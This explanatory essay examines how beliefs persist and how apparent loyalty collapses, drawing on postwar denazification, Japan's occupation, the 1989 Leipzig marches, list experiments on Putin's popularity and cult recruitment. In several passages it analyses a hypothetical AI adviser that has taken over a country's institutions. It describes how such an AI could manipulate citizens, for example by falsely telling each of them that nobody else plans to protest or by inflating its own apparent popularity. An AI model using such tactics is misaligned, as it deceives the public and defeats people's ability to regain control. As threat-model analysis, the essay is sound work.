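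In May 1944, Soviet forces deported the Crimean Tatars, mostly to Central Asia, and many died of hunger and disease. Seventy years later, the political scientists Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed several generations of Tatar families. Chance had played a large part in who died, so they compared families that had suffered more with families that had suffered less. They reported in 2017 that descendants of those who suffered more identified more strongly with their ethnic group, were more hostile to Russia and took part in politics more, but were no more likely to hold radical religious views.

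Violence can also produce obedience that lasts only as long as the threat. In 2019 Arturas Rozenas and Yuri Zhukov published a study of Ukraine, where Stalin's policies had caused a famine that killed millions in the early 1930s. They found that when Moscow could credibly threaten to punish opposition, the communities that had suffered most behaved more loyally than others. When that threat receded, they became more opposed to Moscow than others, and this was still true generations later.

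Force, like persuasion, can therefore leave stubborn beliefs, not just damage that crews can repair. Engineers in the blacked-out country could replace every transformer, and people might still distrust one another, especially if the attacker had used citizens to inform on their neighbours. But the content of the beliefs matters as much as how long they last. The Tatars' grandchildren resented the state that had deported their families, and in Ukraine the harshest treatment eventually produced the most opposition. Such resentment could help people reverse a seizure of power.

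### How could a belief last for six centuries?

When the plague reached Germany in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and in some towns mobs or councils murdered the whole Jewish population. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the 1920s. Of these towns, 235 had carried out such pogroms. Voigtländer and Voth treated the pogroms as a sign of existing prejudice, so they tested whether hatred lasted, not whether violence created it.

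In the 1920s, violent attacks on Jews took place in 19 of 232 towns that had had a medieval pogrom (8.2%) and in one of 88 towns that had not (1.1%). In 1928, the Nazi Party won 4.0% of the vote in the towns with a medieval pogrom and 2.7% in the others. Voigtländer and Voth found similar differences when they compared towns typically about 20 miles apart.

The ratio for attacks is fragile, since one more attack in the towns without a medieval pogrom would have cut it from about seven to less than four. A medieval pogrom was also a poor predictor of whether a particular town had an attack in the 1920s, because more than 90% of the towns with such a pogrom had none.

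Parents alone could hardly have kept such a difference alive. About 23 generations passed between 1349 and 1928. If each generation passed on 80% of the difference between two towns, only about 0.6% (0.8^23) would be left. Even at 90%, only about 9% would be left. Something else in the town would have had to renew the belief, as the persuader does in the simple model of repeated conversations.

Voigtländer and Voth suggest several ways antisemitism could have lasted from the Middle Ages into modern times. Passion plays often portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, and churches displayed obscene carvings of them. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a fourteenth-century attack on its Jews every year until 1968. Most of the towns were small, and few outsiders moved there or married in. The link between medieval and modern antisemitism was weaker in trading cities such as those of the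 Hanseatic League, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750, where newcomers had not inherited the local hatred.

Over a few generations, families may matter more. In *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth report evidence that German parents passed antisemitic attitudes on to their children. Their 2015 study found that in towns where Nazi teaching had worked best, committed antisemitism was also more common among people born after 1945, even those born after 1975. It was more common than the towns' older voting record would predict, so the teaching seems to have influenced people who never received it.

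Age at exposure probably matters too, but it is hard to separate from length of exposure. The Nazis had the most lasting effect on people who were children at the time, whereas in East Germany the effect was strongest among older people, who had also lived under the regime longer.

### Patterns on a map

Morgan Kelly, an economist at University College Dublin, argues that many studies comparing places mistake coincidence for the effects of history. Nearby places are alike in almost every way, so two unrelated features that vary gradually across a map, such as rainfall and church attendance, can correlate by chance. Researchers who treat each town as a separate piece of evidence will then be far too confident that the two are related.

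Conley and Kelly showed this with 250 imaginary towns in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024; published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025). They gave each town a random "historical" value and an unrelated random "modern" value, both similar to those of its neighbours. They then calculated the t-statistic for the relationship between the two values, which is its estimated size divided by its standard error. Researchers usually take a t-statistic above about 2, in either direction, as evidence of a real relationship, because chance alone should produce one only about 5% of the time. In these simulations, 38% of the t-statistics were above 2 and 8% were above 4. Neighbours were so alike that averaging over the 250 towns was only about as precise as averaging over 12 independent ones.

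They then retested a leading result from each of 30 published persistence studies. They controlled for broad geographical patterns by adding a flexible surface, and grouped the places into a few large blocks, usually four, instead of treating hundreds of neighbouring places as independent. Only two of the 30 results remained statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. *Understanding Persistence*, an earlier paper by Kelly, applied simpler checks to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half.

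The link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote narrowly failed the test. If there were no real connection, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 7% of the time, and a more conservative method could not rule out an effect of zero. For Nunn and Wantchekon's result on trust in neighbours, the corresponding figure was 58%. That result remained after a simpler adjustment for geography but disappeared once Conley and Kelly used the flexible surface and separated out three regions of western Nigeria.

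These tests can also miss real effects. With only four blocks, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 instead of 1.96 to count as significant. Conley and Kelly stress that a failed test means only that the available data cannot settle whether history had a lasting effect.

In *Persistence* (2020), a survey of the field, Voth replied to Kelly's earlier work. He accepts that some researchers try many combinations of variables until one appears to work, but he questions the critics' methods and concludes that persistence is real. He finds studies more convincing when they measure the same trait at both dates, such as hatred of Jews in 1349 and 1928, than when they link different things, such as ancient technology and modern incomes. Measuring the same trait makes a coincidence less likely before any testing, but it does not increase the number of independent towns in a study.

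Kelly's criticism has less force against comparisons that do not rely on geography. The main finding about Nazi schooling compares people born in different decades, and the Chinese study compares year groups within provinces as the textbooks changed. The finding that Nazi teaching worked best in antisemitic towns is less secure because it compares places. The study of the Ukrainian famine has the same potential weakness, but Conley and Kelly did not test it. Lupu and Peisakhin compared families, so their study of the Crimean Tatars is better evidence that violence can shape beliefs for generations than the research on the slave trade. However, families with a stronger sense of identity may also remember and report more of their losses.

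## Did the re-education of Germany and Japan change minds?

Beliefs in Germany and Japan changed a great deal after 1945, when the Allies tried to change most people's minds there using tribunals, purges, new textbooks and licensed newspapers. When researchers surveyed Germans born in the 1930s, five or six decades after the war, about nine in ten were not committed antisemites. But the change in both countries took decades and followed a crushing military defeat, and in Germany most of it came after the occupiers had dropped their harshest measures.

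### From questionnaires to amnesties in Germany

Germany surrendered in May 1945 and came under American, British, French and Soviet military government. The Allies began denazification, the removal of Nazis and their ideas from public life. In the western zones it started with arrests, internment and dismissals (Capoccia and Pop-Eleches, *Trying Perpetrators*, 2024). The Americans made every adult in their zone fill in a questionnaire about their past. The British and French, who were keener to keep the administration running, required one only from senior staff in public bodies.

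In March 1946 a new law in the American zone passed most of the work of denazification to German tribunals, and the British and French soon adopted similar systems. The tribunals put each person into one of five categories, which the AlliiertenMuseum in Berlin lists as major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and persons exonerated. About 22,000 members of newly licensed democratic parties staffed the 545 tribunals. Defendants could call witnesses and appeal, but they had to prove their innocence.

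Capoccia and Pop-Eleches count 3.66 million cases in the three western zones. More than 1.4 million ended early, many through amnesties. The tribunals exonerated over 1.2 million people and convicted 931,106, most of them followers who were fined or demoted. These totals are rough. German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)* reproduces government figures that show 3.62 million people subject to the law in the American zone alone, 2.5 million of whom received an amnesty. Tribunals there handled 950,126 cases and found only about 24,000 people (2.5%) to be offenders or major offenders.

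Other courts tried war crimes. The three western Allies convicted more than 5,000 Nazis, sentenced over 800 to death and executed almost 500, according to *The Judiciary and Nazi Crimes in Postwar Germany*.

The occupiers also tried to change what Germans read and learned. They withdrew Nazi textbooks and dismissed many teachers. As Dalton explains in *Changing Political Cultures*, they gave newspaper licences only to people with strong democratic views, and set up youth groups to counteract the Hitler Youth. The historian Geoffrey Giles writes that the American plan was to change the Germans' character by sociological and psychological means, "without their even noticing it". That would count as manipulation because the plan hid its aim, even though that aim was democracy.

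By mid-1948 the western Allies wanted West Germany on their side against the Soviet Union, and many Germans were accusing the denazification tribunals of corruption and favouritism. Denazification began to wind down. In 1950 the new West German parliament advised the states to end all but the most serious cases, and by 1953 every state had changed its laws accordingly. A federal law of 1951 let most dismissed civil servants return to public employment. The historian Tony Judt reported in *Postwar* (2005) that former Nazis made up 94% of Bavaria's judges and prosecutors in 1951, and 77% of its finance ministry's staff.

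### What Germans told pollsters

The American military government ran 72 major surveys in its zone of Germany between 1945 and 1949. It repeatedly asked whether National Socialism had been a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out. In November 1945, 53% chose "a good idea badly carried out", according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*. The figure fell to 42% in July 1946 but was back up to 55% in August 1947, so two years of occupation had not reduced this sympathy. It was strongest among people under 30, who had grown up under the Nazis; 68% of them chose that answer in August 1947.

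The question had no fitting answer for someone who missed the full employment of the Nazi years but despised the racial laws. In July 1947, people who excused National Socialism preferred economic security to individual liberty by 70% to 22%, so many of them may have been thinking of jobs.

People also had reasons to give a safe answer. The interviewers were Germans whom the Americans had trained, and they drew their samples from ration records, according to *The support of Germans for extermination of Poles and Jews*, an article in the Polish magazine Do Rzeczy. Respondents may have suspected that the occupiers could trace them, at a time when people could lose their jobs over a Nazi past. Fear would have pushed them towards calling Nazism a bad idea, so real sympathy was probably higher than the polls showed. The rise in reported sympathy between 1946 and 1947 might then mean that people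 had become less afraid rather than more sympathetic.

Re-education was also losing public support. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)* records that satisfaction with denazification fell from 57% to 34% between March and December 1946. When pollsters made people choose between National Socialism and communism, the share who preferred National Socialism rose from around 15% in 1946 to 40% in February 1949, though by then the answers partly reflected fear of the Soviet Union. In 1951, almost half of West Germans still said things had gone best for Germany between 1933 and 1939, according to History Today's *Good Times, Bad Times*.

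Opinion moved during the 1950s. The Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach, a German polling organisation, asked four times whether it was better for Germany to have no Jews in the country. Landschaftsverband Rheinland's *Coming to Terms with the Past* gives the results:

| Answer | Dec 1952 | Apr 1956 | May 1958 | May 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, it is better | 37% | 29% | 22% | 18% |
| No, it is not | 20% | 35% | 38% | 40% |
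| Undecided | 43% | 36% | 40% | 42% |

The share who said yes halved and the share who said no doubled, but eighteen years after the war, more than four in ten still would not commit to either answer.

Admiration for Hitler is harder to trace, partly because of how Allensbach asked about it. *The Decay of Support for Monarchy and the Hitler Regime* (Boynton and Loewenberg, 1974) quotes the German wording. Interviewers first said that the war had destroyed everything built up between 1933 and 1939, and much more, then asked whether Hitler would have been one of the greatest German statesmen without the war. That introduction encouraged people to say yes, and 41% did in May 1959. Only 30% did in June 1961, but the share who said no barely changed, from 42% to 43%, while "don't know" rose from 17% to 26%. The 1961 survey also took place during Adolf Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem for organising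 the deportation of Jews to the death camps, when praising Hitler would have been unusually awkward. Presumably some people had changed their minds and others had become less willing to say what they thought.

Far fewer people wanted the Nazi regime back. In August 1960, 5% of West Germans favoured another man like Hitler in power and 85% did not, according to JTA's *85 Percent of Germans Say They Do Not Want Another Hitler* (1960). Dalton reports that only a bare majority preferred a democratic system in the early 1950s, but that by the mid-1960s almost everyone agreed democracy was the best form of government.

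### Did punishing Nazis make better democrats?

The occupation zones offer a rough natural experiment, because the Allies drew the boundaries for military and diplomatic reasons and then punished people differently on each side. In *Democracy and Retribution* (2019), Capoccia and Pop-Eleches used this to compare West German states in surveys from 1953, 1955 and 1957. Residents were less likely to oppose a one-party state where tribunals had convicted more people as offenders, and generally more likely to oppose it where tribunals had convicted more people as followers. Both patterns were stronger among people who read newspapers often or had many acquaintances, who were therefore more likely to know what the local tribunals had done.

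Their explanation is that most Germans saw the accused as people like themselves who had followed orders. In 1952 a former general called the Allies' list of German war criminals a roll of honour and said the real criminals were the Allies, who had bombed cities. More than half of a national sample thought his remarks were essentially or partly correct. People with that view might consider a fine fair but think a labour camp was vindictive.

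However, the finding depends on only about ten states, so the thousands of interviews provide far fewer independent comparisons than they seem to. *Lustration and Political Attitudes* (2014), an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, was more favourable to strictness. It reported that the stricter American and French approaches had reduced support for nationalist parties and one-party rule, but had also lowered turnout and satisfaction with democratic parties. It found no broader rethinking of the Nazi past. The results may differ because the earlier paper compared whole zones, while the later one compared harsh and light punishments within them.

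*Trying Perpetrators* looks at the defendants themselves. In the 1957 survey, 12% of people said they or a relative had suffered because of denazification. In states with few convictions, the people Capoccia and Pop-Eleches identified as probable defendants scored more than two-thirds of a standard deviation below others on an index of support for democracy. In states with many convictions, there was no clear gap. Fairer procedures also raised defendants' support for democracy, but only to the level of everyone else's. People who bore no grudge may not have said they had "suffered", so the survey probably overrepresents the resentful. Even so, the two studies together suggest that punishing many people mildly did less damage than punishing a few severely.

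### Japan and its emperor

In Japan, the Americans under General Douglas MacArthur governed through the existing government. From January 1946 they barred about 210,000 people from public positions. Roughly four in five were military officers, and fewer than one in a hundred were civil servants. When the occupation ended in April 1952, the ban still applied to about 9,000 of them. An international court in Tokyo convicted 25 wartime leaders and sentenced seven of them to hang. Nobusuke Kishi, who had served in the wartime cabinet, spent three years in prison as a suspected war criminal but never faced trial. He became prime minister in 1957.

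MacArthur kept Emperor Hirohito on the throne and shielded him from trial. In January 1946 he warned Washington that trying him might require a million troops to keep order. MacArthur's staff then drafted a new constitution in about a week. It made the emperor a symbol of the state without political power, gave sovereignty to the people and renounced war. The Japanese parliament debated and amended the draft, and the constitution took effect in May 1947 and went unamended for the next 75 years. In a newspaper poll of 2,000 people in May 1946, 85% supported the emperor's new role, but the sample overrepresented educated people, and American censors had forbidden the press to say who wrote the draft.

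The occupiers quickly changed what Japanese schools taught. They suspended lessons in morals, history and geography at the end of 1945, and pupils inked over militarist passages in their old textbooks. A 1947 law committed education to peace and democracy. The occupiers also let newspapers criticise Japan's wartime leaders, but not the occupation.

In *Embracing Defeat* (1999), the historian John Dower argued that many Japanese actively embraced democracy because they were exhausted by war and felt betrayed by their leaders. He also thought that sparing the emperor obscured who was responsible for the war, and that censorship taught people to defer to authority. In *Partners for Democracy* (2002), Ray Moore and Donald Robinson gave Japanese politicians and officials a larger part in making the constitution than Dower did. The conservative critic Jun Etō had argued earlier that American censorship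 instilled a foreign view of the war in the Japanese.

Japanese surveys also point to slow change. In 1953 the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in Tokyo began asking whether people should leave everything to good political leaders, if such leaders appeared, instead of discussing matters among themselves. Agreement fell from 43% that year to 23% in 1973.

### Why did opinion change?

The tribunals and purges seem unlikely to have been the main cause of the change in German opinion, because sympathy for National Socialism held steady at the height of denazification and fell after it ended. New schools and newspapers could have had a slower effect. A child who started school in 1946, for example, would not have been included in surveys of adults until the late 1950s or later.

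Defeat immediately discredited the Nazi leaders and removed the people who had been repeating their message. But two years later about half of Germans still thought Nazism was a good idea, so defeat alone did not convert them. Defeat also does not explain what they came to believe instead, because East Germans had lost the same war and, after forty years of communist rule, wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did.

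Economic recovery fits the timing better. Merritt notes in *Political Perspectives in Germany* (1980) that West Germany was in ruins in 1949 and had full employment by 1955. If people had remembered the 1930s fondly for jobs and order, they had much less reason to do so once a democracy supplied both. Dalton reports that by the 1960s, West Germans overwhelmingly named the Federal Republic as the best time in their history. But prosperity arrived alongside new schools, a free press and stable government, and no survey can cleanly separate their effects.

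Generational replacement can explain only part of the early change. Suppose a fifth of adults in 1963 had come of age since 1952, and none of them thought Germany was better off without Jews. If the people they replaced had held typical views, the share agreeing would have fallen from 37% to about 30%. It actually fell to 18%, so many older people must have changed their answers. Replacement mattered more later. The under-30s who were so sympathetic in 1947 were in their thirties and early forties by 1960, when JTA reported that most of those who wanted another Hitler were between 30 and 50.

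Elites had their own reasons to adapt. Merritt observes that politicians who identified too closely with the Nazi past had little future in West Germany. Reinstated officials had salaries and pensions to protect. Ritter (1999) explains that the war and the land reform that followed destroyed the power of the Junkers, the great landowners of the east, who might have resisted. Reinstating officials also created a moral problem. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Accountability for Nazi Crimes* notes that a substantial number of West German judges had close ties to the regime whose crimes they were supposed to try.

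### Why Iraq went differently

American officials had Germany in mind when they occupied Iraq in 2003. In May the occupation authority banned senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment, and a week later it dissolved the army, leaving several hundred thousand armed and trained men without work. De-Baathification affected between tens of thousands of people, by the lowest estimates, and the hundreds of thousands that Capoccia and Pop-Eleches mention. Many teachers and doctors had joined the party to get or keep a job. Sunni Arabs, who had dominated the old state, widely saw the purge as punishment of their whole community, and some former officers joined the insurgency.

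Germany had also dismissed people on a large scale, but it took most of them back within a few years, and the occupiers faced almost no armed resistance. The United States had about 1.6 million troops in Germany at the surrender and roughly 150,000 in Iraq in 2003. Iraq's collapse into civil war had other causes too, including looting, sectarian rivalry and foreign fighters, so it is unclear how much the purge contributed. *Regime Change*, which draws lessons for Iraq from Germany, attributes West Germany's success in building institutions to "probably nonreplicable circumstances".

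Those circumstances included an outside power that had already removed the old rulers and taken control of the schools, courts and newspapers. In the persuaded country, the AI adviser would control many of those institutions. Its opponents would have to win back at least some of them before starting anything like the re-education of Germany, and most people might then take twenty years to change their minds.

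## Why can apparent mass loyalty collapse suddenly?

West Germans took about twenty years to turn firmly against Nazism and towards democracy, but public loyalty to East Germany's communist government collapsed in about six weeks in the autumn of 1989. The economist Timur Kuran argues that loyalty can disappear this fast when much of it was never real. People who dislike their rulers often hide their views while the opposition looks weak. Once enough of them stop hiding their views, the others have less to fear from speaking out.

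### Private opinions and public ones

Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference they show to others. Preference falsification means stating a public preference that differs from the private one. In Kuran's model, people know that one more protester will hardly affect who governs, so they weigh only how others will treat them and how much they dislike pretending.

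Let *S* be the share of people who openly oppose the government, and let *x* measure how far a person privately prefers the opposition, from 0 to 1. In a simplified version of the model, supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*) to that person, and supporting the opposition is worth *S* + *x*. The first term in each sum is the benefit of having company, and the second is the comfort of being honest. The person joins the opposition when

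*S* + *x* > (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), or *S* > 1 − *x*.

The value 1 − *x* is the person's threshold. Someone with an *x* of 0.8 strongly prefers the opposition but stays quiet until 20% of the population has spoken out. If the police start punishing opponents and this lowers the value of opposing by 0.4, the threshold rises by 0.2, and the same person waits for 40% even though their opinion of the government hasn't changed.

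### Ten people

Kuran applied the theory to eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), using an example of ten people. Their thresholds, as percentages of the group, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever anyone else does. That means 10% of the group is protesting, but the next two people are waiting for 20%, so nobody else joins.

Now suppose an official treats the second person badly, and that person's threshold drops from 20% to 10%. One protester is now enough to bring them out, which raises turnout to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, then the fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting. Only the last person, who was waiting for all ten, stays at home.

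The average threshold has barely changed, from 47% to 46%. If the third person's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, only two people would have protested after the second person's bad experience. To predict the collapse, an observer would need to know the thresholds of particular people, who may not know their own until they have to decide whether to protest.

Kuran collected examples of well-informed people who failed to see a revolution coming. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell in 1979, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who replaced him, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. After the East German revolution, Kuran had a polling institute ask East Germans whether they had expected it a year earlier. About three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

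Rulers can make such surprises more likely by keeping people ignorant of one another's views. Communist Czechoslovakia conducted opinion polls, but every issue of the official bulletin that reported them carried a notice to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

### Leipzig in 1989

On 25 September 1989, about 5,000 people marched along Leipzig's ring road after the Monday prayers for peace at St Nicholas' Church. The police seemed surprised and did not intervene, according to *September 25, 1989*, an account by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig. The museum's page for the following Monday, *October 2, 1989*, reports a crowd of up to 20,000.

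The decisive test came on 9 October. The Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany* reported that the East German leader, Erich Honecker, told a Chinese visitor that day that attempts to destabilise socialism were as futile as Don Quixote's charge at a windmill. Many people expected soldiers to fire on the marchers, but about 70,000 came, according to Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations*, and the evening ended peacefully. European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989* puts the next crowd, on 16 October, at 120,000. Honecker resigned on 18 October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

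These figures are rough. For 23 October, the Los Angeles Times' same-day report *E. Germans Hold Big Protests* put the crowd at more than 100,000, while German History in Documents and Images gives an estimate of 250,000. Even the lowest estimates imply about twentyfold growth in four weeks. The crowd grew without help from the party newspapers, which did not mention a demonstration until 17 October, according to the Berliner Zeitung (2025). East Germans learned about the marches from one another and from West German television.

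In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied 42 of the Monday demonstrations, in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. In Kuran's model, a growing crowd makes it safer to say what one already thinks. Lohmann argues that people also learned something new from the crowds about how bad the regime was, so some private opinions must have changed as well. The demonstrations died out slowly once people had little left to learn from them.

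*Rationality, Revolution and Revolt*, a paper that sets out this kind of model, adds that a protest's effect depends on how its size compares with what people expected. Moderates are crucial because the public learns little from a march by lifelong dissidents, who would have marched anyway, while a march by cautious neighbours suggests that discontent is widespread.

Neither model explains why the marches began when they did. Tens of thousands of East Germans had left for the West that summer through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and their departure encouraged those who stayed to protest openly. Soviet troops had crushed an East German uprising in 1953, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks in 1989. If he had sent them out, thresholds would have risen sharply.

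### Tunisia in 2010 and 2011

Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, officially won almost 90% of the vote in 2009. In December 2010 a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread across the country, and Ben Ali fled four weeks later. Slee (2013) writes in *Notes on Identity, Institutions, and Uprisings* that the Arab uprisings of 2011 seemed to fit the models of Kuran and Lohmann because they were sudden and began without strong opposition movements.

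Bouazizi's act, however, was a much larger shock than the tiny change in the ten-person example. A theoretical paper by Correa, Nandong and Shadmehr suggests why that might matter. Under certain assumptions, one large, sudden increase in people's grievances brings about protest far more effectively than a series of small increases that add up to the same total. Everyone notices a large shock and knows that others have noticed it too. The saboteur in the blacked-out country would have caused such a shock on the first day, while the AI adviser in the persuaded country, who acquired the budget, the police and the courts one at a time, might never cause one.

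### Measuring hidden dissent

Researchers cannot discover hidden dissent by asking about it directly, so they often use list experiments, which let people answer honestly without revealing whether they support a particular person. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran one in Russia (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2015). They showed a random half of respondents the names of three politicians and asked how many, but not which, they supported. The other half saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin. In January 2015 the first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they did.

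The team repeated the experiment several times and reported the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). The table shows support for Putin, with 95% confidence intervals for the list estimates. Most surveys used two different lists.

| Survey | Asked directly | List experiments |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 86% | 81% (70–91), 79% (69–89) |
| March 2015 | 88% | 80% (69–90), 79% (70–88) |
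| November 2020 | 63% | 54% (44–64), 50% (41–58) |
| February 2021 | 63% | 40% (31–49) |
| March 2021 | 63% | 40% (30–50), 44% (36–53) |
| June 2021 | 69% | 46% (36–56), 48% (38–57) |
| June 2022 | 84% | 63% (54–72), 55% (46–64) |

With about 1,600 respondents, each survey could measure direct answers to within about 2 percentage points but list estimates only to within about 10, because the other names on the list add a lot of random variation.

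The later surveys may overstate how many Russians were pretending to support Putin. Taken at face value, they suggest a fifth or more, but people seem to undercount when a list gets longer, a flaw known as artificial deflation. The team found similar gaps in placebo experiments with politicians whom Russians had no reason to fear criticising. In March 2021, 56% said directly that they supported Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, while the list experiment gave 34%. For Leonid Brezhnev, the long-dead Soviet leader, the figures were 61% and 39%.

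Subtracting the gap for Castro, the placebo, from the gap for Putin gives a crude correction. In June 2022, using lists of politicians, the gap between direct and list estimates was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro. The remaining 7 points have a margin of error of roughly 12, so they could easily be chance. With lists of everyday statements, the gap was larger for Castro (31 points) than for Putin (29). The correction assumes that people undercount both men equally, which Frye and colleagues warn may not be true. On balance, they think Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some pretence.

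List experiments can also overstate support. Someone who supports nobody on the list reveals this by answering zero, so a frightened person might answer one instead. In January 2015, a third or more of the respondents whose list included Putin answered one. If all of them actually supported nobody on the list, his support would have been only about 45%. The team considered this implausible, because many of them probably supported Putin and none of the others.

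### Feigned and sincere support

Feigned support can vanish in weeks because, unlike sincere support, it can end without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a persuasive ruler has won over seven of the ten people, whose thresholds are all 90, while the other three have thresholds of 0, 10 and 20. The three dissidents protest, but nobody else joins them, even if the police do nothing. For the protest to grow, the opposition first has to win over at least some of the seven.

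East Germans stopped displaying loyalty to the communist government within weeks, but many kept wanting a larger role for the state for decades after reunification.

Force tends to produce feigned support, since a threat gives people a reason to obey but no reason to approve. Successful persuasion tends to produce sincere support. On this measure, loyalty in the blacked-out country is more likely to reverse suddenly if the saboteur becomes less able to punish people. The Ukrainian communities hit hardest by Stalin's famine similarly turned against Moscow once its threats weakened.

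However, the two kinds of support can turn into each other. Living Economics, an educational website, explains that private doubts may die out if nobody voices them, so that people come to believe what they once only pretended to believe. A child who hears nothing but praise for the saboteur cannot tell that the parents are pretending.

Sincere support may also be shallow. PONARS Eurasia's *Why we should be confident that Putin is genuinely popular in Russia* pointed out that the supporters detected by the list experiments might stay loyal through anything or desert him at the slightest provocation. Putin's approval in direct questioning fell by 25 points between March 2015 and November 2020 without a revolution.

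Persuaded people also consider what others seem to believe. Richard Ngo's *Power Lies Trembling* (2025), a review essay that discusses Kuran's work, quotes a 1970s finding that 18% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 47% believed that most white Americans did. Ngo argues that defending a view in public often persuades others less through the arguments than by showing that someone holds it.

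The persuaded country might therefore become more fragile than it looks. In the chatbot experiments, most of the change in people's opinions disappeared within a year. If citizens' enthusiasm for the AI adviser faded in the same way, but each citizen thought everyone else still trusted it, they might all end up feigning support without anyone noticing the change. A single minister's public criticism might then start a collapse. The adviser could delay this by renewing people's enthusiasm, or just by telling each citizen how popular it still was.

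### How much does the theory explain?

Nobody measured the Leipzig marchers' thresholds beforehand, so researchers infer them from what happened. This makes the theory hard to test, because if a protest spreads, they conclude that the thresholds were close together, and if it fizzles out, they conclude that there was a gap. Interviews after a revolution are little help, because people who supported the old rulers have good reason to say they never did. Kuran's firmest prediction is that revolutions will keep surprising people, but they might do so even if the theory were wrong. Some specialists had forecast unrest in eastern Europe by the mid-1980s, but they had not foreseen that the communist governments would put up so little resistance.

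*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested the theory's logic with computer simulations. Cascades could happen but were rare, and their likelihood depended on what people knew about one another. This is consistent with Kuran's view that preference falsification usually keeps regimes stable. It also means that even good evidence of hidden dissent is little help in predicting whether a regime will fall this year or in forty years.

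Dissent can also come into the open without bringing down the government. In Belarus in 2020, huge crowds marched against President Alexander Lukashenko after a disputed election. The security forces stayed loyal, arrested thousands of people, and kept him in power. In June 1989, four months before the Leipzig marches, the Chinese army ended the protests in Beijing by shooting people. Ngo's essay also discusses the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied military coups and found that officers mostly want to be on the winning side. A ruler whom most officers dislike can survive as long as each officer expects the rest to obey.

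Surveillance can stop a protest much earlier. In the ten-person example, a ruler who could identify the person with a threshold of 10 would need to arrest only that person. The original protester would then be alone again, because everyone else would be waiting for more people to join. Without that knowledge, the ruler would have to frighten all ten. Chinese censors already seem to concentrate more on the spread of protest than on dissent itself. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts reported that the censors left much harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

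East Germany's secret police had well over 100,000 informers but did not know who would march on 9 October. An AI adviser that talked privately with most citizens every day might have a much better idea. It could reassure undecided people one at a time, or tell each of them that nobody else was planning to go.

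## What makes recruited followers leave or stay?

The Leipzig marchers could drop their show of loyalty in an evening because most had given the government little beyond outward obedience. A ruler also depends on committed followers, who work full time for the cause, recruit others or fight for it. Most people who join demanding movements leave within a few years, often without outside help. Those who stay have often lost the friends and careers they might have gone back to, or have done things a court might punish.

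### How many recruits stay?

In the 1970s many parents in America and Britain believed that young people could not resist the workshops of the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. The sociologist Eileen Barker (1984) tested this belief in *The making of a moonie* by following about a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in 1979. According to a review of the book in The Spectator (1984), only 10% of such guests (8% in another account) joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. By either figure, at least half of those who joined had left within two years.

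The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern in America. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, he tested guests at several points in a 21-day series of workshops. Of the guests, 71% left after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than people who dropped out late in the series, but they didn't accept the church's teachings more firmly or feel closer to the group.

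The church's critics replied that 4% is a lot for one weekend. The evangelist Billy Graham persuaded about 1% of his audiences to come forward, and those people went back to their jobs rather than becoming full-time followers. At a 4% rate, a ruler who needed 10,000 full-time followers would have to invite 250,000 guests. That is a great many for a church, but not for an AI system that already talks to everyone.

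### The fight over deprogramming

From 1971 some parents hired "deprogrammers", who seized their adult children, locked them in a room and argued with them for days until they renounced the group they had joined. The parents reasoned that the group had brainwashed their children, and that taking someone away by force did not violate their freedom if they could no longer choose freely.

Parents had reason to worry. Recruiters at the church's Boonville camp in California often hid which church they belonged to until guests had stayed for some time. One recruit wrote in a memoir, described in The New York Review of Books, that a member listened in on his calls home and that he was working for the church full time barely six weeks after his first dinner there. In 1978 more than 900 people died at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana run by a different American group.

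But the deprogrammers themselves used confinement and relentless argument, and Barker's figures show that the supposed brainwashing failed on about nine guests in ten. Courts gradually turned against deprogramming. In 1977 a California appeal court stopped five sets of parents from taking legal custody of their adult children to have them deprogrammed. In 1995 a jury awarded almost $5 million to Jason Scott, whom deprogrammers had abducted from a Pentecostal church when he was 18. The verdict bankrupted the Cult Awareness Network, which had referred his mother to the deprogrammers.

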